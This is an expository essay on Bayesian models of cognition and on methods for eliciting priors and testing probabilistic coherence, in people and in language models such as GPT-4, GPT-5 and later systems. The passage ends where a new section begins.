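Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for sampling from distributions that are hard to calculate. Each algorithm builds a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the one you want to sample from. Griffiths and Kalish showed that iterated learning with sampling is one of these algorithms, the Gibbs sampler. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths built a different chain, in which people only have to choose between two objects.

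The participant sees the current object x and a slightly altered version x*, and says which one belongs to category c. The chosen object becomes the current one, and the computer alters it again. Sanborn and Griffiths assume that people choose the new object with probability

p(x* | c) / [p(x* | c) + p(x | c)]

Under Luce's choice rule with a power of 1, people choose the new object 75 per cent of the time if it is three times as probable in the category as the old one. In the long run, the chain spends three times as long on the more probable object, so a record of its positions shows the distribution. If people's choices follow a different power, the record shows the distribution raised to that power. Its peaks are in the right places but are too narrow or too wide.

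The result shows what people think members of a category look like, such as the range of shapes that count as a giraffe. Like a prior, this is a hidden distribution, but it is over objects rather than hypotheses.

Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories they had taught people. Participants learned that the heights of farmed fish followed a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 centimetres, while ocean fish could be any height within a fixed range. They then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. The recovered means were close to the true ones, but the spreads tended to be too large. The test somewhat favoured the method because the analysis excluded 10 of the 50 participants, eight of them for having three chains that started from different heights and never crossed. A second experiment used stick figures that could vary in nine ways, and one participant's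 chains produced recognisable giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

### Using the same methods on GPT-4

A researcher can put a language model in the participant's place in any of these chains. In a 2022 paper, Griffiths, Takateru Yamakoshi and Robert Hawkins used a related kind of chain to probe the priors of BERT, an older language model. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 which of two colours, written as numerical codes, better matched a lemon, a strawberry or one of four other objects. The colours recovered from these chains of choices were generally closer to people's than the colours GPT-4 gave when asked directly for a code. For lemons, the most probable colour from the chains was about a quarter as far from people's as the colour GPT-4 gave directly.

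But the whole distributions barely overlapped. The distributions from the chains of choices were between 0.81 and 0.98 away from people's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Some of this gap may come from the method, since Zhu and colleagues spread 500 samples per chain over 1,800 small regions of colour space. The human data also came from a different task, in which people moved a slider and the experimenters averaged five people's settings.

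In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) were the first to use full iterated learning to recover GPT-4's priors. Each answer supplied the numbers for the next prompt, while the network's weights stayed fixed. For each question, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1, so each token was sampled with exactly the probability the model gave it. The method assumes, but does not show, that GPT-4 responds to a prompt roughly as a Bayesian learner would.

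In one task, GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments without a certain protein and in 16 with it. It then predicted how many of 100 fragments would have the gene active in each condition. Zhu and Griffiths used these answers to calculate two strengths between 0 and 1, w₀ for the background causes and w₁ for the protein. If the protein promotes the gene's activity, the gene's probability of being active with the protein present is 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). If the protein suppresses it, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). The computer used these formulas to generate the fragments for the next round, and the chains settled after seven or eight rounds.

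This task came with a further test. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 a new set of questions, with different numbers of fragments, and compared its answers with the predictions of three Bayesian models. The first had a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. The second had a "sparse and strong" prior, which expects few causes that nearly always work, with a setting taken from studies of people. The third used the prior recovered from GPT-4's own chains. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between predicted and actual answers, on the scale from 0 to 1:

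| Prior | Correlation (promotes) | Error (promotes) | Correlation (suppresses) | Error (suppresses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Recovered from GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's prior. The recovered prior does best on three of the four measures, but its lead over the uniform prior is small. An error of 0.19 means predictions were typically off by about 19 fragments in 100. Some error would remain even with the correct prior, because the models predict the average of the posterior, and GPT-4's answers will scatter around that average if they are single samples.

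For everyday quantities, Zhu and Griffiths used the six questions from *The wisdom of individuals*. The most common values in GPT-4's final answers matched people's. The rest of the distribution sometimes differed, especially for the length of pharaohs' reigns, which GPT-4 judged more accurately than people did. Answers about lifespans settled after two rounds, but answers about film takings took 11 of the 12 rounds. Zhu and Griffiths made all these comparisons with people by eye, as they did for the causal task, because the human results were available only as graphs in earlier papers.

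Zhu and Griffiths also tried questions that GPT-4 usually avoided answering directly. They asked when AI would surpass humans in all areas if it reached human level by a given year, then drew the next year at random between 2024 and the answer. The median final answer was 2042. This probably does not reveal a prior about superhuman AI, because the result depends heavily on the chain's rule for choosing the next year. A program with no information about AI that always added ten years to the given year would produce answers averaging 2044.

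### The coin that always lands heads

In the 2024 paper, the most surprising result came from telling GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and asking it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. A computer used the predicted proportion to simulate 10 flips for the next round. The final answers formed a U-shaped distribution, with most near 0 or 100 heads. Taken as GPT-4's prior, this distribution gives most of its probability to coins that almost always land on the same side. People's answers in similar experiments had the same shape, again judged by eye.

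*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a language model just copies the proportion it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 flips leads it to predict 70 in 100. The next 10 simulated flips might include 8 heads, or 6, and the number drifts from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10. The model then predicts 0 or 100, respectively, in every later round. The distribution of final answers is therefore U-shaped, even though the model has used no prior.

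Griffiths and Kalish had already warned about states that a chain can enter but never leave. If there are several, the chain's final state depends on where it started. With copying, the expected number of heads stays the same from one round to the next, so a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30 per cent chance of ending at all heads. With sampling from a posterior, the starting point should eventually make no difference. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30, 50 and 70 per cent heads, which average 50 per cent, so copying would eventually produce equal peaks at the two ends, as a symmetrical U-shaped prior would.

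Cui and Yu therefore repeated the coin task with different starting points on six other models, all at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Final answers in the coin task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails, depending on the start as copying predicts |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Tends to avoid all heads |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around half heads |
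| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Mostly low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o avoided predicting 0 heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. Cui and Yu attribute its final answers to the procedure, not to a belief that coins always land heads. The U shape evidently isn't a general feature of language models, and in GPT-4o-mini it results from copying the observed proportion. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its U-shaped prior could still be real. One way to find out would be to ask it the same question many times. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a model that copies the proportion would predict 70 heads in 100 flips every time, but a model that samples with an extreme U-shaped prior would give answers with a standard deviation of about 14.

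The lifespan result held up better, with all six models converging on similar distributions. None answered with the man's current age, as a model would if it considered only the likelihood. Cui and Yu take this as evidence that the models sample their answers. But people who always choose the most probable lifespan also reach the same answer wherever they start, as in the chain that got stuck at 80. The result therefore shows that the models have some prior expectation about lifespans, but the spread of their answers may not match the spread of that prior. Cui and Yu did not repeat the causal task, and all six of their models date from 2024.

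## Do Bayesian models explain human behaviour or only fit it?

A Bayesian model can fit people's answers without explaining them, because researchers choose its prior, likelihood and response rule, and different choices will often fit just as well. A good fit is stronger evidence when researchers base those choices on something other than the answers, such as public records of how long people live. Critics argued in 2011 and 2012 that researchers do this too rarely. Griffiths and other modellers replied, and the two sides also disagreed about what a Bayesian model is supposed to claim.

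### Can the models fit anything?

Moving objects often look slower when contrast is low, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion with a Bayesian model. A faint image is weak evidence about speed, so the viewer's estimate depends more on the prior. The model assumed a prior that favours slow speeds, though Weiss and his colleagues admitted they had no direct evidence for that prior. Other experiments found that fast objects often look faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that the model could fit this too if the prior rose again at high speeds.

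Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, consider this typical. Another of their examples is that professional goalkeepers usually jump early for penalties, although they save more when they wait to see where the ball is going. An analysis from 2009 makes the early jump rational by assuming that goalkeepers feel worse about a goal after standing still. But if they waited, a loss function that counted only goals would make waiting rational too. Xue and Rahnev (2026) point out in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* that even a rule of thumb that uses the most informative clue and ignores the rest can look like Bayesian inference with an extreme prior.

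Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a related complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They objected to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, and compared this to behaviourism, which also set mental mechanisms aside. They thought modellers seldom measured the environment people were supposedly adapted to, and made little use of data about mental processes. Chater, Goodman, Griffiths and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011) that nobody holds the view Jones and Love attacked, and that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and compare rival models.

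Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) gave the fullest reply to the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They argue that an experiment can refute a model of one phenomenon but not the framework used to build it. The germ theory of disease is such a framework, and scientists keep it because it leads to successful new predictions. They add that other frameworks leave the modeller just as much to choose. A neural network model, for example, requires choices of architecture, learning algorithm, starting weights and training set. The choices in a Bayesian model are easier to notice because the modeller has to state the prior and likelihood openly.

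This is fair about the framework, but it means readers have to judge each model separately and check whether the researchers fixed its parts before they saw the answers. The 2006 study of everyday predictions is a mixed case. The priors for lifespans and film takings came from public records, so the students' answers could easily have contradicted the model. The revised prior for pharaohs at least came from a separate question, but the prior for time on hold came from the answers themselves, so the good fit there doesn't test the model.

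In their reply, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) worried that another prior and likelihood would probably fit the same data, though they said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. They also worried that modellers rarely compare their models with serious non-Bayesian alternatives. Any sensible theory of a mind that learns from experience will make predictions similar to those of a Bayesian one, so a good fit alone favours neither. They consider the rival model in *The wisdom of individuals*, a person who remembers only two examples, to be a straw man.

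Marcus and Davis (2013) added that researchers select the tasks they report on as well as the models. For example, people are fairly good at judging whether a tower of bricks will fall but make well-known mistakes about other physical events, so the choice of task can decide whether people look optimal. Marcus and Davis also found that the response rule differed from one paper to another. Goodman, Griffiths and colleagues defended the models in *Relevant and Robust* (2015), partly by arguing that the approach does not require people to be optimal at everything. The point about response rules is harder to dismiss. Many of these rules are versions of Luce's choice rule with different powers, so a researcher can estimate the power from the data instead of picking a rule, but this adds one more adjustable number.

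### Two models with the same answers

Suppose 28 per cent of people say that the 50-year-old man will live to 60, 62 per cent say 80 and 10 per cent say 100. People who follow the squaring rule would give these answers if their prior were that 25 per cent of men die at 60, 50 per cent at 80 and 25 per cent at 100. People who answer with a single sample from the posterior would give the same answers if their prior were 22, 65 and 13 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone which rule people follow or which prior they hold.

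Asking about men of other ages doesn't help tell the two groups apart, because a man's age only rules out lifespans shorter than that age. If the man is 70, in both groups 86 per cent say 80 and 14 per cent say 100.

More evidence of the same kind does help. Suppose people hear that the man was under 60 at two meetings, each in a year picked independently at random from his life. The second meeting multiplies the probability of a lifespan of 60, relative to 80, by 80/60, or about 1.33. The ratio of "60" answers to "80" answers grows by the same factor among samplers and by its square, about 1.78, among squarers.

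| What people know about the man | Squaring rule, prior 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | Sampling, prior 0.22, 0.65, 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, at age 50 | 28%, 62%, 10% | 28%, 62%, 10% |
| One meeting, at age 70 | 0%, 86%, 14% | 0%, 86%, 14% |
| Two meetings, both before age 60 | 42%, 53%, 5% | 34%, 58%, 7% |

Each cell gives the shares of people who answer 60, 80 and 100. The difference is so small that a researcher would need about 235 people, on average, before the answers favoured the right model by 20 to 1.

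Even this test assumes that both groups use the same likelihood. Suppose some people sample, have a prior of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, and mistakenly count every meeting twice. Their answers match those of the squarers after any number of meetings. If the prior, likelihood and response rule are all unknown, no experiment of this type can identify them, however many people take part. *PriorProbe* (2026), which concerns how individuals read facial expressions, describes the difficulty of separating priors from likelihoods as a central limitation of inferring priors from behaviour. Researchers usually get around it by assuming that everybody has the same likelihood and by using ambiguous stimuli, which give the prior more influence.

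The same thing happens with continuous quantities. If a person's prior and sensory noise are both Gaussian, the estimate is a weighted average of the stimulus and the mean of the prior, and the weights depend only on the ratio of the two spreads. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has one of 5, the stimulus gets a weight of 0.8. It gets the same weight if the standard deviations are 20 and 10. Straub and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simulated data in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024). They could not recover both spreads because the absolute sizes had little effect on behaviour.

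### When can behaviour identify the parts of a model?

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, answer this question mathematically for tasks in which people estimate a continuous quantity. In a typical task, a person sees a tilted bar and reproduces its angle θ. The model has three unknown parts: how precisely the visual system registers each angle, measured by the Fisher information J(θ); the prior over angles; and the loss function. The loss is the size of the error raised to some power p, so a higher p makes large errors relatively worse.

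As long as the sensory noise is small, the precision is always recoverable. Researchers can work it out from how much the responses to neighbouring angles overlap. If they also know the loss function, they can recover the prior from the person's systematic errors. For squared error (p = 2), the average error at angle θ is approximately

bias(θ) = (1/J(θ)) × (log prior(θ))′ + (1/J(θ))′

where the dash stands for the slope. The first term pulls estimates toward angles with a high prior probability, and the second pushes them away from angles that the visual system registers precisely.

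If the loss function is unknown, the prior is usually unknown too. With one small level of noise, a person with prior₁ and power p₁ gives the same responses as someone with power p₂ and the prior

prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. Someone who penalises squared error and thinks all angles equally common will respond just like someone with p = 4 who thinks vertical bars are twice as common as diagonal ones, or someone with p = 8 who thinks they are eight times as common. If J is the same everywhere, however, the extra factor is constant, so the researcher can recover the prior without knowing the loss function.

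Researchers can address this by varying the noise, for instance by showing the bar for different lengths of time. Different pairs of prior and loss function usually predict different changes in the errors as the noise grows. Hahn and colleagues prove that two small noise levels are enough to recover all three parts for almost every possible model, even if the researcher doesn't know how large the noise is. In simulations, using four noise levels instead of one could help more than using twice as many trials.

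They checked this on an existing experiment in which people saw striped patches for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, a measure of fit, but the gap could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was split between two durations. Across all 9,936 trials, the model fitted best with a high power in the loss function, such as 8, rather than the squared error that many researchers assume, and with a nearly uniform prior.

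The exceptions to "almost every" model include one that researchers often use for quantities such as the length of a time interval. It assumes that noise grows in proportion to the quantity (Weber's law) and that the logarithm of the quantity has a Gaussian prior. With this combination, extra noise levels don't separate the prior from the loss function. Simulations suggest that researchers could separate them by first getting people used to a different range of intervals, so that their prior changes.

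The theorems don't cover choices between separate hypotheses, as in the lifespan example or the sorting task. They also assume that the person is a Bayesian observer, so recovering a unique prior doesn't show that the person has one.

### Does matching the posterior make people rational?

The statement that a Bayesian model accounts for some behaviour can mean three different things: that people are rational, that their minds carry out Bayesian calculations, or only that the model is a convenient way to describe what they do.

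In 2011, Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks challenged the claim about rationality. The standard arguments for Bayesian rationality imply that people should pick the answer with the highest expected utility. If only a correct answer counts, people should always say 80 for the 50-year-old, because that is right more often than answering with one sample. So researchers who cite a group's posterior-like distribution of answers as support for a theory of rational inference are relying on choices that the theory would normally count as mistakes. The distribution might also come from people who all choose their best answer but have different priors.

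Griffiths and colleagues reply that matching a posterior is still striking. In simple gambling tasks, people often choose each option about as often as it pays off, which they could do by repeating a choice until it fails. Matching a posterior, however, requires some mechanism that approximates Bayesian inference. This is a good answer to the question of whether people combine prior knowledge with evidence, but showing that it is also rational to answer from one sample requires Vul and colleagues' argument that further samples aren't worth the time.

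Falk Lieder and Griffiths turned that kind of argument into a general method in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). The researcher lists the procedures a mind could use and finds the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time or effort it takes. One application is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered. If people start from that number and adjust in small steps, and each step improves the estimate by less than the one before, it can make sense to stop early and accept the remaining error in exchange for a quicker answer.

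The method brings the mind's limits into the analysis, which is what many critics wanted. It also lets researchers adjust the penalty it assigns to thinking. If they don't measure that penalty separately, some value of it may make almost any hasty answer look sensible. A better test is to change the time available or the reward for accuracy and see whether people's answers change by the predicted amount.

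*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (Levy, 2023) argues that approximate models can't establish rationality in the philosopher's sense, which requires beliefs to follow the rules of probability exactly. Levy's main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. A person imagines the scene repeatedly, using roughly Newtonian physics and uncertain estimates of where the bricks are, and counts how often the tower collapses. People's judgments fit about three to seven imagined runs, far fewer than a physicist would use.

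People in such experiments sometimes judge that "the tower will fall and the red bricks will land in front of the blue ones" is more probable than "the tower will fall". This is a conjunction fallacy, because two events can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. A person who imagines only a few runs can commit it by chance. If the true probabilities are 0.4 for both events and 0.5 for the fall alone, and a person imagines one run for each question, the combination will seem more likely 20 per cent of the time. But these errors average out over many people, so a consistent fallacy needs another explanation. Defenders of the model have suggested that people save effort by imagining only some of the bricks. Levy argues that a model with this addition may well be correct, but that the people it describes are reasoning fallaciously.

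Levy thinks people can't still be called approximately rational, because "approximation" normally implies either that someone is deliberately trading accuracy for ease or that the result comes close to the right answer. A person who unknowingly imagines a tower three times meets neither condition. He also objects to replacing the Bayesian standard with resource rationality, because whether a belief fits the evidence is a separate question from whether forming a better one would have been worth the effort.

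The second half of that objection is convincing, but it weakens the research less than it might seem. Griffiths and colleagues had already written that not even the most fervent Bayesian believes people are optimal. They use optimal solutions to explain why people behave as they do. For instance, people find it hard to tell apart speech sounds that are close to a typical example of a vowel. Several models of the mechanism already reproduced this effect, and a Bayesian analysis suggested that they all worked because each approximated the best solution to identifying a sound through noise. An explanation like this can be correct even if people's solutions are imperfect, but it can't support the statement in a recent textbook, quoted by Levy, that in these models the mind "behaves like a capable data scientist".

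### Are the models claims about mental processes?

Under Bowers and Davis's strict definition, a Bayesian process requires the mind to store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two for at least some of the competing hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that no modeller believes the mind does this. They mention a model in which people remember past examples and respond according to how similar each one is to the new case. The remembered examples serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood, so the answers are approximately Bayesian even though the person uses only memory and similarity.

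Bowers and Davis were unconvinced, and listed papers in which leading modellers, including Griffiths, seemed to be describing how the mind works. Some researchers explicitly claim to do this. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes that children really have causal models of the world and that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which they learn them.

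Xue and Rahnev suggest answering this question separately for each task. Their "explicit-Bayes hypothesis" is that the mind's procedure for a given task applies Bayes' rule, possibly with a mistaken prior. Suppose people decide whether a briefly flashed pattern belongs to category A or B. They might compute the posterior probability of each category, or just check whether the evidence for A exceeds some threshold. These procedures can give identical answers in a simple experiment. Xue and Rahnev therefore recommend combining, say, four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast, because a wrong model is unlikely to fit all 64 conditions.

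The best evidence so far concerns confidence. If people apply Bayes' rule, their confidence in a decision should follow its posterior probability. In the comparisons Xue and Rahnev cite, models in which confidence follows the raw strength of the sensory evidence did better. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary, and two of the three studies are their own. If Bayesian models repeatedly did worse in such comparisons, that would be strong evidence against a reading like Gopnik's in those tasks, though Bayes' rule might still describe the problem people are solving.

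### Bayesian models without optimality

*Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers, 2017) proposes that researchers can use Bayesian models without claiming that people behave optimally. It separates models that set a standard of optimal behaviour from descriptive models, which only express a psychological theory. In a descriptive model, the prior represents what people assume, whether or not it is true, and researchers estimate it from behaviour. The students who expected pharaohs to reign for 30 years were wrong about Egypt, but a model with that belief as its prior describes their predictions well.

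This avoids most of the objections about rationality, but it limits what the model can explain. If a prior matches public records, the researcher can say that people make certain predictions because the world is that way. A prior inferred only from people's answers can't support that explanation. It also makes the identifiability problem worse, because the researcher can no longer check the prior independently against the environment.

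### What evidence would count against a model?

The model in which people sample from a posterior with a prior of 0.22, 0.65 and 0.13 predicts that 34 per cent of a large group will say 60 after hearing about two meetings. If 42 per cent said 60, the model would be wrong. A researcher could then make it fit by assuming that people count each meeting twice and changing the prior to match. To rule that out, the researcher could fix the prior and the likelihood before anyone makes a prediction, by asking people how many men live to each age and how likely they would be to meet a man at 50 if he were going to live to 80.

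A mismatch between people's priors and the real frequencies, as with the pharaohs, counts against the claim that people are well adapted to their environment. A claim about mental processes also has to fit confidence ratings, reaction times and the way one person's answers change from one occasion to the next. A purely descriptive model can fail because the prior recovered from one set of questions does not predict the same people's answers to another set, or because a rival model predicts new answers better. The neural network that Lake and colleagues trained on the number game predicted new answers better than the Bayesian model they started from, so that Bayesian model is at best an incomplete description of how people play the game.

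## Do a language model's answers express one coherent set of beliefs?

The answers of the strongest models of 2026 mostly express one coherent set of beliefs. A single number, read as a degree of belief, predicts how such a model will answer many different questions about the same uncertain fact, and the probabilities it gives for related facts are nearly consistent with one another. Weaker models do worse on both counts. But a language model learns by predicting text, so it may also favour answers simply because they are common in writing.

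### Why common answers have an advantage

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out how training on text should affect answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

p(question | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the question. The second is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If only one answer fits, as in arithmetic, the first factor is zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a neural network only estimates these probabilities, so wrong answers also get some probability, which depends partly on how common they are.

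Suppose a list contains 29 letters. The network's evidence favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 2, but 30 is four times as common in text. The odds of answering 29 rather than 30 are 3/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, so the chance of answering 29 is 3/11, or 27 per cent. If both numbers were equally common, the chance would be 60 per cent. The calculation is often easier in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because the two influences are added instead of multiplied. Here, 0.41 from the evidence plus −1.39 from the text gives −0.98.

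McCoy and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, so the program always picked the most probable token. With the odds above, the answer would be 30 every time, and it would change to 29 only if the evidence favoured 29 by more than 4 to 1. A moderate difference in how common two answers are can therefore cause a large difference in accuracy. Their analysis is at Marr's computational level, so they don't claim that the network calculates the two factors separately.

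In 2023, GPT-4 behaved as predicted. It counted lists of 30 letters far more accurately than lists of 29. Another task used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. It tended to err towards more natural text, such as "Annabeth" for the made-up name "Annathon".

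Encoding and decoding are the same operation in this cipher, so comparing them can test whether GPT-4 had simply had less practice with unusual words. When GPT-4 encoded messages, the sentence was the input and the answer was always gibberish. Its accuracy was 21 per cent for ordinary sentences and 11 per cent for improbable ones. A lack of practice should matter about equally in both directions, so the much larger gap in decoding suggests that the probability of the answer has a separate effect on accuracy.

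Writing out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable, the latter nearly matching GPT-4's earlier score on ordinary sentences. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

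Models have improved greatly since then, and the newest ones may make too few mistakes on these tasks for accuracy to be informative, but the amount of reasoning they use still can be. For example, o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second-letter version, which is rarer.

The probability of a piece of text also differs from a degree of belief because the same belief can be put in different words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a medical prompt with "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. If someone rewords the prompt, these might become 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the total probability that the case is urgent is 0.60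 both times.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Nobody needs to know the true chance of rain to notice that something is wrong with a forecast of 60 per cent for rain and 50 per cent for no rain. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory together, whether or not they are accurate. Two common tests use sums that should equal zero:

P(A) + P(not A) − 1

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

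*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains how incoherent beliefs can cost someone money. A person who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 0.60 and 0.50 for bets that each pay 1 if won. If one of the outcomes must happen, this person pays 1.10 to receive exactly 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather in England, such as whether a random day in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold, and half were about politics. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero.

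In people's answers, sums that add two probabilities and subtract two, such as the second one above, average close to zero. Sums that add one more probability than they subtract average above zero, and those that add two more are about twice as far above it. The language models' answers showed the same pattern, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero.

One explanation of the human pattern is the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020. It assumes that people have coherent beliefs but consult them by drawing a few samples, for example by imagining ten days and counting the rainy ones. They then pull the result toward one half, because ten samples are not much to go on. A simple version adds one imaginary day with rain and one without, so a count of x rainy days in ten becomes an answer of (x + 1)/12. Here is what this does, on average, to a set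 of perfectly coherent beliefs:

| Event | Belief | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 4/12 |
| B | 0.5 | 6/12 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 2/12 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 8/12 |
| B but not A | 0.4 | 5/12 |

The sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is still zero, because the pull toward one half affects the added and subtracted terms equally. But P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), which should also be zero, is now 1/12.

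The average of P(A) + P(not A) − 1 also stays at zero (4/12 + 8/12 − 1), so neither common test can detect this bias. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would pass both. Passing is therefore weak evidence of coherent beliefs unless the model also passes tests with unequal numbers of additions and subtractions.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near one half and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against the mean looks like an upside-down U. People's answers show the same pattern, and the Bayesian Sampler predicts it. With ten samples, the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.13 if the belief is 0.5 and 0.08 if it is 0.1. But many other processes would produce the same shape, since answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

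A rival to the Bayesian Sampler assumes that people misread some of their samples at random, and it explains the human data in a similar way. In both models, the beliefs are coherent even though the answers aren't. Zhu and Griffiths accept that they can't decide between the two from their results. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting text can be described as a kind of Bayesian inference, but this is a conjecture about how language models work.

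### Are newer models more coherent?

GPT-5 almost perfectly passes the simplest test of coherence, which is whether the probabilities it gives for an event and its negation add up to 1. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave it questions about which candidate would win which states in the 2020 US election, which people had answered before the election. For each of the 553 participants, they asked GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, sex, education and region. On average, people's totals missed 1 by 0.248 and GPT-5's missed it by 0.00004. But GPT-5 sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy, giving "A and B" a higher probability than the less likely of the two events. Unlike people, it never gave the combination a higher probability than both events.

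Models have also become less like people in how much their judgments vary. The judgments of the eight reasoning models in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) almost never varied as much as people's.

Other tests give more mixed results. The five models in *OptimismBench* (2026) broke the conjunction rule in at most 10 per cent of cases, but their probabilities moved the wrong way in about 30 per cent of cases when the size of a cause changed. The second failure may have more to do with knowledge of causes than with the rules of probability.

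The results also depend on how researchers measure a model's probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. When they used the network's probability of starting its answer with "yes", the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to state its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122. The first method usually gave sums that were too low, and the second gave sums that were slightly too high. With the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. Li and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning, so these figures may understate what it can do.

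Coherence also depends on whether the model's earlier answers are in its context. Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities from separate chats often broke the rules of probability, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single chat. But a model that has just written "0.6" for a claim can get the probability of its negation by subtracting from 1, so coherence within one chat may reflect arithmetic more than stable beliefs.

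Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set a harder test and asked every question in a separate chat. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile factory will close, and the model sees how often some of them have been right before. One source, a newspaper, might be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The factory will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure should be

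0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model can get all these numbers wrong and still be coherent, as long as its direct answer about the factory equals the total calculated from them. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, had an average gap of 0.37 in log odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near one half. On a simpler check, all seven models nearly always gave probabilities that added up to 1 across all the alternatives.

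Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log odds. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Many of Gemini's gaps had the same sign in all three wordings, so averaging would not remove them.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a large gap can be used to flag an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the correct one. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while the others used between 1,100 and 16,900.

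### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test coherence by checking whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict what a model will do when someone asks about the same fact in a new way.

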